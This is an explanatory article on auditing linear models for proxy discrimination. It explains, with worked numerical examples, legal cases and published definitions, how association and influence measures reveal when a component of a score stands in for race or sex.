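# Proxy discrimination in linear models: testing the parts of a model for indirect use of protected attributes

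## Proxies and why removing race or sex from the data is not enough

Proxy discrimination is the use of seemingly neutral information in place of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which a decision should not depend. A lender that never asks about race may still score applicants by postcode, which in a segregated city carries much of the same information. The concern arises wherever organisations use statistical models to rank people or set the prices they are charged, as in lending, insurance, hiring and criminal justice. Linear models are among the simplest of these, and an auditor can break a linear model's score into its parts and check them for proxies.

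### A lender's score

A linear model computes a score, Ŷ, by adding up weighted features: Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. Each X is a recorded fact about a person, and each β is the weight on that fact. The term βᵢXᵢ is feature i's contribution to the score.

A hypothetical lender calculates a risk score from two features. X₁ is the number of payments an applicant missed last year, with a weight of 2. X₂ is 1 for applicants from the northern postcode of a town and 0 for those from the southern one, with a weight of 3. An applicant from the north who missed two payments scores 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7, and a higher score means a worse offer. The lender has 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, and the protected attribute Z is 0 for group A and 1 for group B.

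| | Northern postcode | Southern postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 40 | 10 |

In each of the four cells, half the applicants missed no payments and half missed two, so payment history is independent of group and address.

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. Half the applicants live in the north, so X₂ has a mean of 0.5, every applicant's value is 0.5 away from that mean, and the variance is 0.25. Multiplying a quantity by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, so the postcode contribution 3X₂ has a variance of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. The contribution of missed payments has a variance of 4, calculated the same way.

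Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. It is the average, over all people, of the first quantity's difference from its mean multiplied by the second's. With postcode and group, the product is +0.25 for 80 applicants (northern members of B and southern members of A) and −0.25 for the other 20, so the covariance is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Covariance depends on the units of the two quantities. Correlation removes the units by dividing the covariance by the square roots of the two variances, which here gives 0.15 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Multiplying a quantity by a positive weight does not change its correlation, so 3X₂ has the same correlation of 0.6 with the group as X₂.

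The variance of a sum of two terms is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. The lender's two contributions have zero covariance, so the whole score has a variance of 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. If the contributions tended to move in opposite directions, their covariance would be negative and the score would vary less.

### Leaving the attribute out

Removing race and sex from the data prevents a model from using them openly. Researchers call this blindness, or fairness through unawareness, and it is a legal requirement in US credit scoring. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only protected characteristic that may be a variable in a credit score. But Tschantz (2022) observes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that blindness has little support among researchers, because machine learning can in effect reconstruct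 the hidden attribute from the remaining features.

Suppose the invented lender's loan officers used to rate applicants by hand, giving two points for each missed payment and adding five if the applicant belonged to group B. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a real case of similarly biased records. In the 1980s, a British medical school used its past admission files to build a program for sorting applications, and the program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

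The lender now fits a linear model to the old ratings, choosing the weights that minimize the squared errors. When the data include the group, the fit exactly recovers the officers' rule of 2 points for a missed payment and 5 for membership of group B. Then the lender deletes the group column and fits again. Northern applicants, four-fifths of whom belong to group B, have an average surcharge of 4 points in the old ratings, while southern applicants have an average surcharge of 1 point. The best fit using postcode gives it a weight of 3, the difference between these averages. The fit also adds 1 point to everybody's score, which doesn't affect comparisons or variance. The result is the score introduced above, which can arise without anyone at the lender intending it.

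Under the blind score, group B's average exceeds group A's by 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8 points, compared with 5 points under the officers' rule, so 36% of the gap remains. That share is the squared correlation between postcode and group, 0.6 × 0.6. The same holds for any single proxy, provided the other features are uncorrelated with both the proxy and the group. Ten northern members of group A now receive part of the penalty that the officers had aimed at group B, and ten southern members of group B avoid it.

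One problem with dropping postcode as well is that other features can also act as proxies. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the lending company Upstart, lists surnames and occupations alongside ZIP codes as features that can carry the same information as the protected attribute, and notes that removing such features reduces predictive accuracy. Names on a résumé can reveal gender, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), and so can a combination of features such as a person's browsing history.

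Combinations of features are harder to deal with than single features. Following earlier work by Weerts and colleagues, Sharma separates simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that together indicate the group. Tschantz gives a realistic example: the language someone speaks at home is a much stronger sign that they are an immigrant when one also knows which country they live in. Weak signals can add up even without this kind of interaction. As another invented example, suppose ten features each have a correlation of only 0.3 with the group and none with one another. Each has a squared correlation of 0.09, so few people would worry about any one of them, but the best weighted sum of the ten has a squared correlation of 0.9. If the lender refitted its model with those ten features in place of postcode, 4.5 of the original 5 points would come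 back.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that, given enough input features, we should expect any protected group to be predictable from them. Banning every set of features that predicts the group would therefore rule out most machine-learned models. Deleting columns until none correlates with the group is a poor policy for the same reason, and a more selective test is needed.

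### Treatment, impact and equal averages

US law addresses discrimination through two doctrines. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a protected attribute to make decisions about people. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral as written affects groups unequally without justification.

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971, has an example of each. According to the opinion, until July 1965 the company's power station at Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in the Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the operating departments. This open racial discrimination was disparate treatment. When the company ended the policy, it began to require a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor, and it soon allowed existing staff without a diploma to qualify by passing two general aptitude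 tests.

Neither requirement mentioned race. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the same two tests. The Supreme Court did not dispute the finding that Duke Power had adopted the requirements without discriminatory intent, but it held them unlawful because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could defend such a practice by showing that it was related to job performance. Duke Power could not show this, since white employees it had hired before the diploma rule had continued to do satisfactory work.

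A proxy can fall under disparate treatment or disparate impact, depending on whether somebody chose it on purpose. In US lending, disparate impact is now in dispute. The CFPB's rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, no longer recognises it. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that civil-rights and community groups have sued over the rule.

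Demographic parity is a statistical criterion that requires equal outcomes across groups. For a numerical score, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define it as equal group averages. The invented lender fails by 1.8 points. It could close the gap by picking 18 of the 50 members of group B at random and taking five points off each of their scores, which lowers the group's average by 1.8. The other 32 members' scores would not change, and those who live in the north would still have three points against them for their address. Yeom and colleagues make this objection with a predictive policing model, and they add that the Supreme Court has declined to treat demographic parity as a complete defence against a claim of disparate impact.

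### Revealing a group and standing in for it

In statistics, "proxy" often means a measurable substitute for something that can't be observed. In that sense, Duke Power's diploma was a proxy for competence. In the literature on discrimination, it means a substitute for the protected attribute, and people use it to make two different claims, which Tschantz compares. One is that postcode is a proxy for race, and the other is that a credit model uses postcode as a proxy for race.

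The first claim is about how well somebody could guess race from a postcode in a population, which doesn't depend on any model. In the invented town, the correlation is 0.6 whatever the lender does. The second claim is about a particular model. If the lender set the weight on postcode to zero, postcode would still predict the group equally well, but the score would not use postcode.

A nonzero weight on a feature that reveals race does not show that the model uses race indirectly. Datta and colleagues describe a bank in a city with two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. The bank lends to applicants from one postcode of each kind. Postcode reveals race in this city, but the bank uses it only to determine whether an applicant lives in one of the two chosen areas, which has no association with race. A test for proxy use therefore has to examine the quantity the model computes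 from a feature, since that quantity can contain less information than the feature itself.

The first claim is also too easy to establish. Almost any two interesting facts about people have some correlation, and Tschantz warns that an auditor could search for such correlations and accuse a great many features on this ground alone. Conversely, the diploma requirement in *Griggs* shows that a feature can have unequal effects without identifying anybody's group. Suppose a workforce has equal numbers of Black and white men (an invented proportion) and the census figures apply to it. The diploma rule would exclude 88% of the Black men and 66% of the white men, but a man without a diploma would be Black with a probability of 57%, so the lack of a diploma is a poor guide to his race.

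Even when a variable is associated with a protected attribute and the model uses it, deciding whether it is a proxy still takes judgment. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The allele is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia uses the test result, but it would be odd to call that result a stand-in for race.

### What the auditor asks

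An auditor of a linear model can ask whether some part of the score stands in for the protected attribute and affects the result. Datta and colleagues asked this about computer programs in general, and Yeom and colleagues adapted the question to linear regression, where a part is a sum of contributions, each counted fully, fractionally or not at all. In the invented score, the obvious candidate is the postcode contribution. Its squared correlation with the group is 0.36, and its variance is 2.25, compared with 6.25 for the whole score. Whether these values are enough for a finding of proxy use depends on thresholds that the auditor has to choose and defend.

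The work starts with the reasons for testing the parts of a model even though its output can look equal across groups, and with exact definitions of a part, association and influence. The next step is to decide whose records form the population and how to learn the protected attribute, which lenders rarely observe and, as Sharma notes, usually estimate. The auditor can then check the features one at a time, which is quick, and afterwards search every combination at once, which catches what the quick check misses. Before anyone relies on the result, the auditor needs to consider whether the verdict depends on how the lender divided the same information into features, and whether contributions cancel one another. After that, it makes sense to decide whether a proxy is justified, ask why a feature received its weight, and repair the model. The limits of the test come last because they determine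 what the auditor may claim.

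## Testing the parts of a model and not only its output

An auditor first has to choose between testing a model's output and testing its parts. An output test needs only records of the model's decisions and whom they were about, and it works the same way on every kind of model. If the auditor can also run the model on made-up applicants, they can change one input at a time to see which inputs affect the result. Testing the parts means reading the model's formula or code and testing the values it calculates on the way to a decision, which requires the owner's cooperation. Datta and colleagues assume that the owner provides the program and accurate data, and has not written the program to evade the test.

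The extra access matters because two models can treat groups identically in their outcomes even though only one of them uses a proxy.

### Four ways to decide on a loan

Datta and colleagues illustrate this with four small decision trees, which are programs that decide by asking a series of questions. All four belong to the bank described earlier, where w₁ and w₂ are the mostly white postcodes and b₁ and b₂ are the mostly Black ones. The bank also knows whether each applicant has expressed high or low interest in a loan, which is unrelated to race. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 people apply from each postcode, the city is completely segregated, and half the applicants in every postcode have high interest.

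| Tree | Whom the bank accepts | White applicants accepted | Black applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | White applicants | 100% | 0% |
| Inferred use | Everyone from w₁ and w₂ | 100% | 0% |
| No use | Everyone from w₁ and b₁ | 50% | 50% |
| Masked use | High-interest applicants from w₁ and w₂, low-interest applicants from b₁ and b₂ | 50% | 50% |

An auditor can detect explicit use by changing the race on an application and seeing whether the decision changes. That experiment is impossible with the inferred-use tree, which doesn't take race as an input, but the auditor can find the problem by comparing acceptance rates.

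The no-use and masked-use trees both accept half of each group, so the association between outcome and race is zero in both. But under masked use, the bank sorts applicants by the racial makeup of their postcode and then gives the Black applicants' offers to those least likely to want them. If 80% of high-interest applicants and 10% of low-interest applicants take up an offer, the masked-use tree leads to 80 loans for white applicants and 10 for Black applicants, while the no-use tree leads to 45 for each group.

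The masking works only because interest is evenly split. If 70% of applicants had high interest, the bank would accept 70% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and an output test would find the gap. Even with an even split, an auditor who looked only at high-interest applicants would see that the bank accepts all the white ones and none of the Black ones. Datta and colleagues mention a system by Tramèr and colleagues that searches for such subgroups, which they regard as complementary to their own method. But a subgroup search needs data on the masking feature, and the number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of features. Someone who can read the tree can see immediately that it uses postcodes.

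### Splitting a program in two

Datta and colleagues define proxy use by splitting a program, p, into two parts: p₁, an intermediate computation that produces a value U, and p₂, the rest of the program, which takes U as one of its inputs. Replacing U with p₁ in p₂ must restore the original program. In the masked-use tree, p₁ can check whether the applicant lives in b₁ or b₂, and p₂ then accepts low-interest applicants if so and high-interest applicants if not. In the invented lender's score, 2X₁ + 3X₂, p₁ can be the postcode contribution 3X₂, which leaves 2X₁ + U as p₂.

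A program has proxy use if at least one such split produces a value that is a proxy for the protected attribute and also influences the result. In the strictest version of the definition, U and the protected attribute must predict each other perfectly, and changing U alone must change the result in at least one case. Perfect proxies are rare in practice, and a single improbable case is very weak evidence of influence, so Datta and colleagues replace both conditions with measures that run from 0 to 1.

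They measure association by normalised mutual information:

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)] / H(U, Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. H(U|Z) is the uncertainty about U that remains when one knows Z, H(Z|U) is the reverse, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The result is 1 if U and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. Relabelling the values, for example by swapping yes and no, does not change the result.

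In the segregated city, race has an entropy of one bit. The answer to "b₁ or b₂?" and race determine each other, so their association is 1. The answer to "w₁ or b₁?" is independent of race, so the association is 1 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0. The full postcode determines race, but race still leaves two possible postcodes, so the association is 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

The measure has to capture how well a value and race predict each other, because a one-way measure would count the full postcode as a perfect proxy. It would then also flag the no-use tree, since the bank's decisions under that tree depend on the postcode. The two-way measure gives a lower score to a value that contains a lot of unrelated detail. In a segregated city with 64 equally large postcodes, half of them white and half Black, the full postcode would have an association of only one-sixth.

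To measure influence, the auditor draws two people at random. The program computes the first person's result in the usual way, and then again with the second person's intermediate value in place of the first person's own. Everything else about the first person stays the same. Influence is the probability that the two results differ:

ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′))]

Here X stands for the first person's features and X′ for the second person's. In the masked-use tree, the second person comes from the other kind of postcode half the time, and the swap then always reverses the decision. The question "b₁ or b₂?" therefore has an influence of 0.5 and an association with race of 1. The question in the no-use tree has the same influence but no association with race.

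The auditor chooses two thresholds, ε for association and δ for influence, and the program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some split reaches both. (The published definition applies the association threshold to the whole program, p, but this looks like a misprint for p₁, which the detection algorithm tests.) The choice of ε can determine whether the auditor flags a harmless program. The no-use tree, for example, has to read the full postcode before testing it, so the full postcode is one of the tree's intermediate values. With four postcodes, this value's association and influence are both 0.5, so an auditor who set both thresholds at 0.5 or lower would flag the tree.

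Neither measure carries over directly to linear models. For the invented lender's postcode and group, normalised mutual information is 0.16, while the squared correlation is 0.36, so a threshold that suits one measure may not suit the other. The influence measure has a more serious problem with numerical scores, because it counts whether a result changed but not by how much. The lender's postcode contribution would have an influence of 0.5 whether the weight on postcode was 3 or 0.003.

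### Why the outputs cannot settle it

It is natural to hope that a cleverer output test would make it unnecessary to open the model. Datta and colleagues list four properties that any definition of proxy use should arguably have:

- **Explicit use.** If the protected attribute is an input and affects the result, the model has proxy use.
- **Preprocessing.** If a model has proxy use, it still has it after someone replaces an input with a calculation that always produces the same value from the other inputs. A bank shouldn't escape by working out race from postcodes instead of asking for it.
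- **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that has no effect on the result does not change the verdict.
- **Independence.** If the inputs taken together carry no information about the protected attribute, the model does not have proxy use.

In a companion paper on privacy, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) prove that no definition can have all four properties if it treats a model purely as a function from inputs to outputs. The proof uses three quantities, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Z is the protected attribute, X is an unrelated coin flip, and Y is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they are the same. Any two of these determine the third, but no single one gives any information about another.

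1. Start with a model that takes Y and Z as inputs and outputs 1 if they differ. Z affects the result, so the model has proxy use by the explicit-use property.
2. Add X as an input that the model ignores. By the dummy property, the model still has proxy use.
3. Replace Y with the calculation that produces it from X and Z. By the preprocessing property, the model still has proxy use.
4. The model now combines X with Z and then combines the result with Z again. The second operation undoes the first, so the output is always X. Z no longer has any effect, and the dummy property allows its removal.
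5. The remaining model outputs X, which is independent of Z. By the independence property, it does not have proxy use, which contradicts the previous step.

For each person, the first and last models give the same result, so a test of the results alone cannot distinguish the models. Yet the four properties require opposite verdicts on them.

One option is to drop one of the four properties. Explicit use is a plausible candidate, since the first model uses Z only to remove the group information from Y, and its output is a fair coin flip. But without that property, a definition could allow a model that takes race as an explicit input and responds to it. Datta and colleagues instead stop treating a model as only a function and look at the text of its program. They restate the four properties in terms of that text, and their definition satisfies all four.

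The text of the model from step 3 still contains Z twice. Changing one occurrence without the other would change the result, so the model has proxy use. A program that returns X has no proxy use, even though it always gives the same output as the model.

The result of testing a model's parts depends on how the program was written. A programmer who wanted to hide a proxy could rearrange the calculation so that no single step produced it, so Datta and colleagues have to assume that the model's owner isn't trying to evade the test. They reduce the problem for sums by allowing the terms to be reordered. The companion paper gives the example of a three-term linear model written as (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + w₃x₃. As written, the program has no step that adds the first term to the last. With reordering, w₁x₁ + w₃x₃ counts as a part of the model, and the test can find a proxy that is spread across those two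 terms.

### What the method found in real data

The detection algorithm checks every part of a program and reports those that reach both thresholds, which shows where each proxy is. Datta and colleagues tried it on a decision tree that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained the tree on UCI Adult, a standard dataset of about 48,000 records, with gender removed. The tree's first question, about relationship status, was influential and strongly associated with gender, since "husband" and "wife" are two of the possible answers. The tree's final output was also associated with gender, so an output test would have detected a problem but not identified the question responsible.

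An auditor who knows which part of a model was flagged can also narrow the finding down. For the companion paper, the researchers trained a decision tree on a 1987 Indonesian survey to predict women's use of contraception, without religion as an input. The algorithm flagged a part that combined education, number of children and age. Within that part, the question about education alone was even more closely associated with religion than the whole part was, and nearly as influential.

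In two other cases, parts of the model had a stronger association with the protected attribute than the whole did, which is closer to masked use. The Japanese Credit data describe 125 applicants for consumer credit and include an expert's lending rules, one of which denies credit to unemployed, unmarried women. Datta and colleagues removed gender and trained a decision tree on the remaining data. The whole tree had an association with gender of 0.005, while its first split, on whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. They add that a lender might be able to justify asking about employment, which is for people to judge after the association is detected.

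Both figures are very small. In a sample of 125 people, two unrelated yes-or-no variables would have an average association of about 0.003 or 0.004 by chance, so the figure for the whole tree is barely distinguishable from zero. Testing many parts of a program also makes chance findings more likely. To guard against this, Datta and colleagues suggest repeatedly splitting the data in two, searching one half for proxies and keeping only those that the other half confirms often enough.

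The second case is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a dispute over promotion exams that 118 firefighters took in New Haven, Connecticut. The city's fire department declined to promote anyone because too few minority candidates had scored high enough, and the US Supreme Court later ruled for the firefighters who sued. Datta and colleagues wrote the original promotion rule as a tree that splits candidates by the position they applied for, then applies a cut-off to their combined score of 77.52 for lieutenant or 80.68 for captain. The association with race was 0.044 for the whole tree and 0.051 and 0.060 for its two branches, so they conclude that each decision was more closely related to race than the procedure as a whole.

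In their explanation, no "non-minorities" met the lieutenant criteria and only three met the captain criteria. The word should be "minorities", since a few lines later they describe a passing lieutenant grade as a perfect sign of non-minority status. According to TheCourt.ca's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, all ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white, and the nine eligible for captain were seven white and two Hispanic candidates. So zero is correct for lieutenant, but the captain count should be two. The last column below applies the formula for normalised mutual information to these counts.

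| Exam | White candidates eligible | Minority candidates eligible | Association with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 10 of 43 | 0 of 34 | 0.084 |
| Captain | 7 of 25 | 2 of 16 | 0.015 |
| Both | 17 of 68 | 2 of 50 | 0.043 |

The figure for both exams is close to the published 0.044, but the figures for the two branches differ from the published ones. Datta and colleagues probably applied each cut-off to all 118 candidates, since their definition requires evaluating every intermediate value over the whole population. Among the people who took each exam, the lieutenant decision was more closely associated with race than the whole procedure was, and the captain decision was less closely associated.

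*Ricci* is also a poor example of a disparity that is hidden in the output. Across both exams, 25% of white candidates and 4% of minority candidates were eligible for promotion, a gap that is obvious when the rates are compared. The association is low mainly because few people of any race were eligible. An auditor who relies on normalised mutual information should therefore also compare the rates, especially when the favourable outcome is rare.

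### Allowing for real differences between groups

Some output tests are more refined than a comparison of rates. Demographic parity, which requires equal outcomes, makes no allowance for groups that really do differ in the quality a model is meant to predict. Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, propose a criterion that does. A model exhibits disparity amplification if the gap between groups in its output is larger than the gap in the quality truly of interest:

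d(Ŷ|Z=0, Ŷ|Z=1) > d(Y′|Z=0, Y′|Z=1)

Ŷ is the model's output and Y′ is the quality of interest. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' probabilities over all possible values. For a yes-or-no output, it is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates. Suppose a model labels 30% of group A and 50% of group B as likely to reoffend. If 35% of A and 45% of B would reoffend, the output gap of 20 percentage points is twice the real gap, so the model amplifies the disparity. If the true rates are 25% and 50%, the real gap is 25 points and the model does not amplify it.

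Usually nobody observes Y′. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only who was arrested again, and the police may arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct. An auditor therefore has to assume something about how the records relate to reality. Yeom and Tschantz take two such assumptions from Friedler and colleagues. Under "We're All Equal", the groups do not differ in the quality of interest, so any output gap is amplification, and a model has to satisfy demographic parity to avoid it. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the records are accurate, and a model avoids amplification if it satisfies equalized odds, meaning that people with the same recorded outcome have the same chance of each prediction whatever their group.

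Since neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, Yeom and Tschantz also consider the case where a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. If recorded rearrest rates differ by 24 points and α is 0.5, the model's output may differ by at most 12 points. The formula is easy to apply, but someone has to justify the value of α, and Yeom and Tschantz leave that to social research and public debate.

They acknowledge that the criterion has limits. Amplifying a disparity can be fair if it helps correct a historical wrong. A model can also avoid amplification while making all its mistakes about one group. For example, if half of each group would reoffend, a model that is right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B would still label half of each group as likely to reoffend, so there would be no output gap.

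The criterion also cannot detect unacceptable computations inside a model, a point for which Yeom and Tschantz cite Datta and colleagues. The masked-use tree, for example, has an output gap of zero, which can't exceed the real gap under any assumption about Y′. In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, they explain that failing the criterion can incriminate a model, but passing it does not necessarily absolve the model, because some part of it may still be a proxy. An auditor whose output test finds nothing still has a reason to examine the model's parts. This is comparatively easy with a linear model, since the weights and the applicants' records are enough to calculate every contribution.

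## The test for linear models: components, association and influence

Yeom and colleagues adapt the definition of proxy use from programs to linear models by changing what counts as a part and replacing the measures of association and influence with ones that suit numerical scores.

### Which parts to test

The terms of a sum can be added in any order, so under the definition for programs, the auditor can count any subset of the contributions as a part. But a subset contains only whole contributions, and the strongest proxy may include just a fraction of one. For example, a program could calculate the score X₁ + 2X₂ as (X₁ + X₂) + X₂. The value in brackets is then an intermediate calculation like any other, but no subset of the contributions X₁ and 2X₂ adds up to it.

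Yeom and colleagues therefore define a component as any sum of the form

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

in which every α is between 0 and 1. An α of 0 leaves a contribution out, 1 includes all of it, and 0.5 includes half. The remainder of the score contains the other share, 1 − αᵢ, of each contribution, so adding the component to the remainder restores the score.

Without limits on α, the auditor would be testing what somebody could build from the features instead of what the model does with them. If the invented lender's weight on postcode were 0.003 instead of 3, for example, an α of 1,000 would make this trivial contribution influential again. A negative α would reverse a contribution's direction, so a feature that raises the score in the model would lower it in the component.

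### Association as squared correlation

The association of a component with the protected attribute is their squared correlation:

Asc(P, Z) = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

Squaring the correlation removes its sign, which doesn't matter here because a component reveals group B equally well whether it is high or low for that group. Yeom and colleagues use correlation, which detects only linear relationships, arguing that a linear model uses no other kind. An example from Tschantz supports this argument. Suppose the protected attribute is the product of two features. A program that can multiply could reconstruct it exactly, but a linear model can only add the features, so it could not easily form a good proxy from them.

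Like normalised mutual information, squared correlation gives a lower score to a component that contains a lot of unrelated detail, because that detail increases Var(P). Swapping the labels of two groups does not change the score, but with three or more groups the score depends on which numbers the auditor assigns to them. Z therefore has to be either a real quantity or a comparison between two groups.

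When Z is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, association is directly related to the gap between the group averages. If p is the proportion of people in the second group, Var(Z) is p(1 − p), and the covariance of P and Z is the gap multiplied by p(1 − p). Substituting these into the definition gives

Asc(P, Z) = (gap in the average of P)² × p(1 − p) / Var(P)

The lender's postcode contribution has a gap of 1.8 points and a variance of 2.25, so its association is 3.24 × 0.25 / 2.25 = 0.36, as before. The whole score has the same gap but a variance of 6.25, so its association is 0.13. Yeom and colleagues write Var(Z) in place of p(1 − p), which is correct only if the groups are coded as 0 and 1, because coding them as −1 and 1 quadruples Var(Z) without changing the gap.

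The formula also shows that the same association can correspond to different gaps between the group averages. With two equal groups, an association of 0.05 means that the averages differ by 0.45 of the component's standard deviation. If one group makes up 10% of the population, the same association means a gap of 0.75 standard deviations. A fixed threshold for association therefore allows a larger gap when one group is small.

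### From changed decisions to variance

The influence measure for programs replaces one person's intermediate value with another's and checks whether the result changes. It derives from *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016), which explains the idea with a moving company's hiring software. The software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. Because these are correlated, an analyst cannot tell from the approval rate for women which one the software uses. The analyst therefore replaces every woman's recorded gender with a randomly drawn value and finds that the approval rate stays the same, while doing this with lifting ability raises it. The random draw breaks the correlation between the replaced input and the others, so the analyst can see the effect of that input alone.

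Yeom and colleagues keep the random replacement but change how they measure its effect. Counting changed results is known as 0-1 loss, because any difference counts as 1 and no difference as 0. That makes sense when the output is a yes or a no. For a numerical score they use squared loss, the square of the difference between the old and new results, which gives large changes more weight than small ones. Averaged over random pairs of people, it is

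E[(Ŷ(X) − Ŷ′(X, P(X′)))²]

As before, X and X′ are the two people's features. Ŷ′ is the first person's score after the second person's component has replaced their own. For a linear model, the expression simplifies in four steps:

1. Before the replacement, the first person's score is the remainder plus P(X).
2. After it, the score is the same remainder plus P(X′).
3. Subtracting one from the other removes the remainder and leaves P(X) − P(X′).
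4. This difference has a mean of zero, so its average square is its variance. The two people are independent draws from the same population, so the variance is Var(P) + Var(P), or 2Var(P).

Replacing the whole score in the same way gives 2Var(Ŷ). Dividing the first result by the second gives the definition of influence:

Infl(P) = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

In the lender's model, half the random pairs share a postcode, so replacing the postcode contribution doesn't change the score. In the other half, it changes the score by three points. The average squared change is therefore 4.5, twice the variance of 2.25, and the influence is 2.25 / 6.25 = 0.36. If the postcode weight were 0.003, the influence would be less than one in a million.

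Multiplying a whole component by one-half leaves its association the same but divides its influence by four. The influences of separate contributions need not add up to 1, and a component's influence can exceed 1 if the rest of the score tends to move in the opposite direction. In a model that Yeom and colleagues trained to predict violent crime in US communities, one component varied so much more than the final score that its influence was 14.5.

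### Axioms that single out variance

Squared loss is a common choice for numerical predictions, but it isn't the only one. In an appendix, Yeom and colleagues therefore give a separate argument for variance, based on three properties that a measure of influence should arguably have:

- Influence is never negative.
- A quantity has zero influence if it is constant, and only then.
- The influence of the sum of two quantities is the sum of their influences.

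These properties contradict each other. If P varies, then P and −P both have positive influence, but they cancel out, so their sum is always zero and has no influence. Yeom and colleagues first restrict the third property to independent quantities, which can't cancel in this way. They then extend it to all pairs with zero covariance, arguing that a linear model cannot use any relationship that covariance does not capture.

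With the third property in this form, influence has to be proportional to variance. To prove this, take any quantity P₁ and an independent quantity Q with the same variance. Q + P₁ and Q − P₁ have zero covariance and add up to 2Q, so

Infl(2Q) = 2Infl(Q) + Infl(P₁) + Infl(−P₁)

The same equation holds for any other quantity with that variance in place of P₁, so the total Infl(P₁) + Infl(−P₁) depends only on the variance. When we add two independent quantities, both their variances and these totals add, so the total must be proportional to the variance.

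The last step is to show that P and −P have equal influence. If they did not, halving P would halve the difference between their influences but divide their sum by four. After enough halvings, the difference would exceed the sum, so one influence would have to be negative, which contradicts the first property.

The constant of proportionality is arbitrary, and Yeom and colleagues set it so that the whole score has an influence of 1. They state the properties for random quantities in general because the third property applies to two uncorrelated parts, which a model with a single input does not have.

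This argument depends mostly on the third property. Someone who preferred to measure influence by standard deviation, which is in the same units as the score, would reject that property, because two uncorrelated contributions with standard deviations of 3 and 4 have a combined standard deviation of 5, not 7. But the choice would make little practical difference, since both measures rank components in the same order. Requiring an influence of at least 0.05 is the same as requiring a standard deviation of at least 22% of the score's.

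### The definition of proxy use

A linear model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if at least one component has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. Both thresholds must be above 0 and no higher than 1. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. They also suggest comparing δ with the influence of each contribution to judge what is reasonable for a given model. The lender's postcode contribution, with 0.36 on both measures, is far above the recommended level.

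The same component has to reach both thresholds, so it must reveal the group and also have a large effect on the score.

### An example with three features

A peer reviewer of the paper by Yeom and colleagues objected that experiments on real data could not validate the test, since nobody knows which proxies the data really contain, and asked for a toy problem with a known answer. The following invented example has one. The protected attribute Z is −1 for half the population and 1 for the other half, so it has a variance of 1. U and W are two other characteristics, with means of zero and variances of 4 and 12. Z, U and W are independent of one another. The model never receives Z, but it has three features:

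- X₁ = Z + U
- X₂ = Z − U
- X₃ = W

The score is Ŷ = X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃. Substituting the definitions of the features gives Ŷ = 3Z − U + W, which has a variance of 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. The covariance of any component with Z is the coefficient of Z in that component. For X₁, the covariance is 1 and the variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so the association is 1/5 and the influence is 5/25.

| Component | Equal to | Variance | Association | Influence |
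|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Z + U | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2X₂ | 2Z − 2U | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| X₁ + 2X₂ | 3Z − U | 13 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| X₁ + half of 2X₂ | 2Z | 4 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Ŷ | 3Z − U + W | 25 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

X₁ and 2X₂ are each weak proxies, because U hides most of the information about the group. But U raises X₁ and lowers X₂, so adding the two contributions removes some of it. Adding X₁ to half of 2X₂ removes U entirely and leaves 2Z, a perfect proxy. The third contribution, X₃, has an influence of 0.48 and no association with the group.

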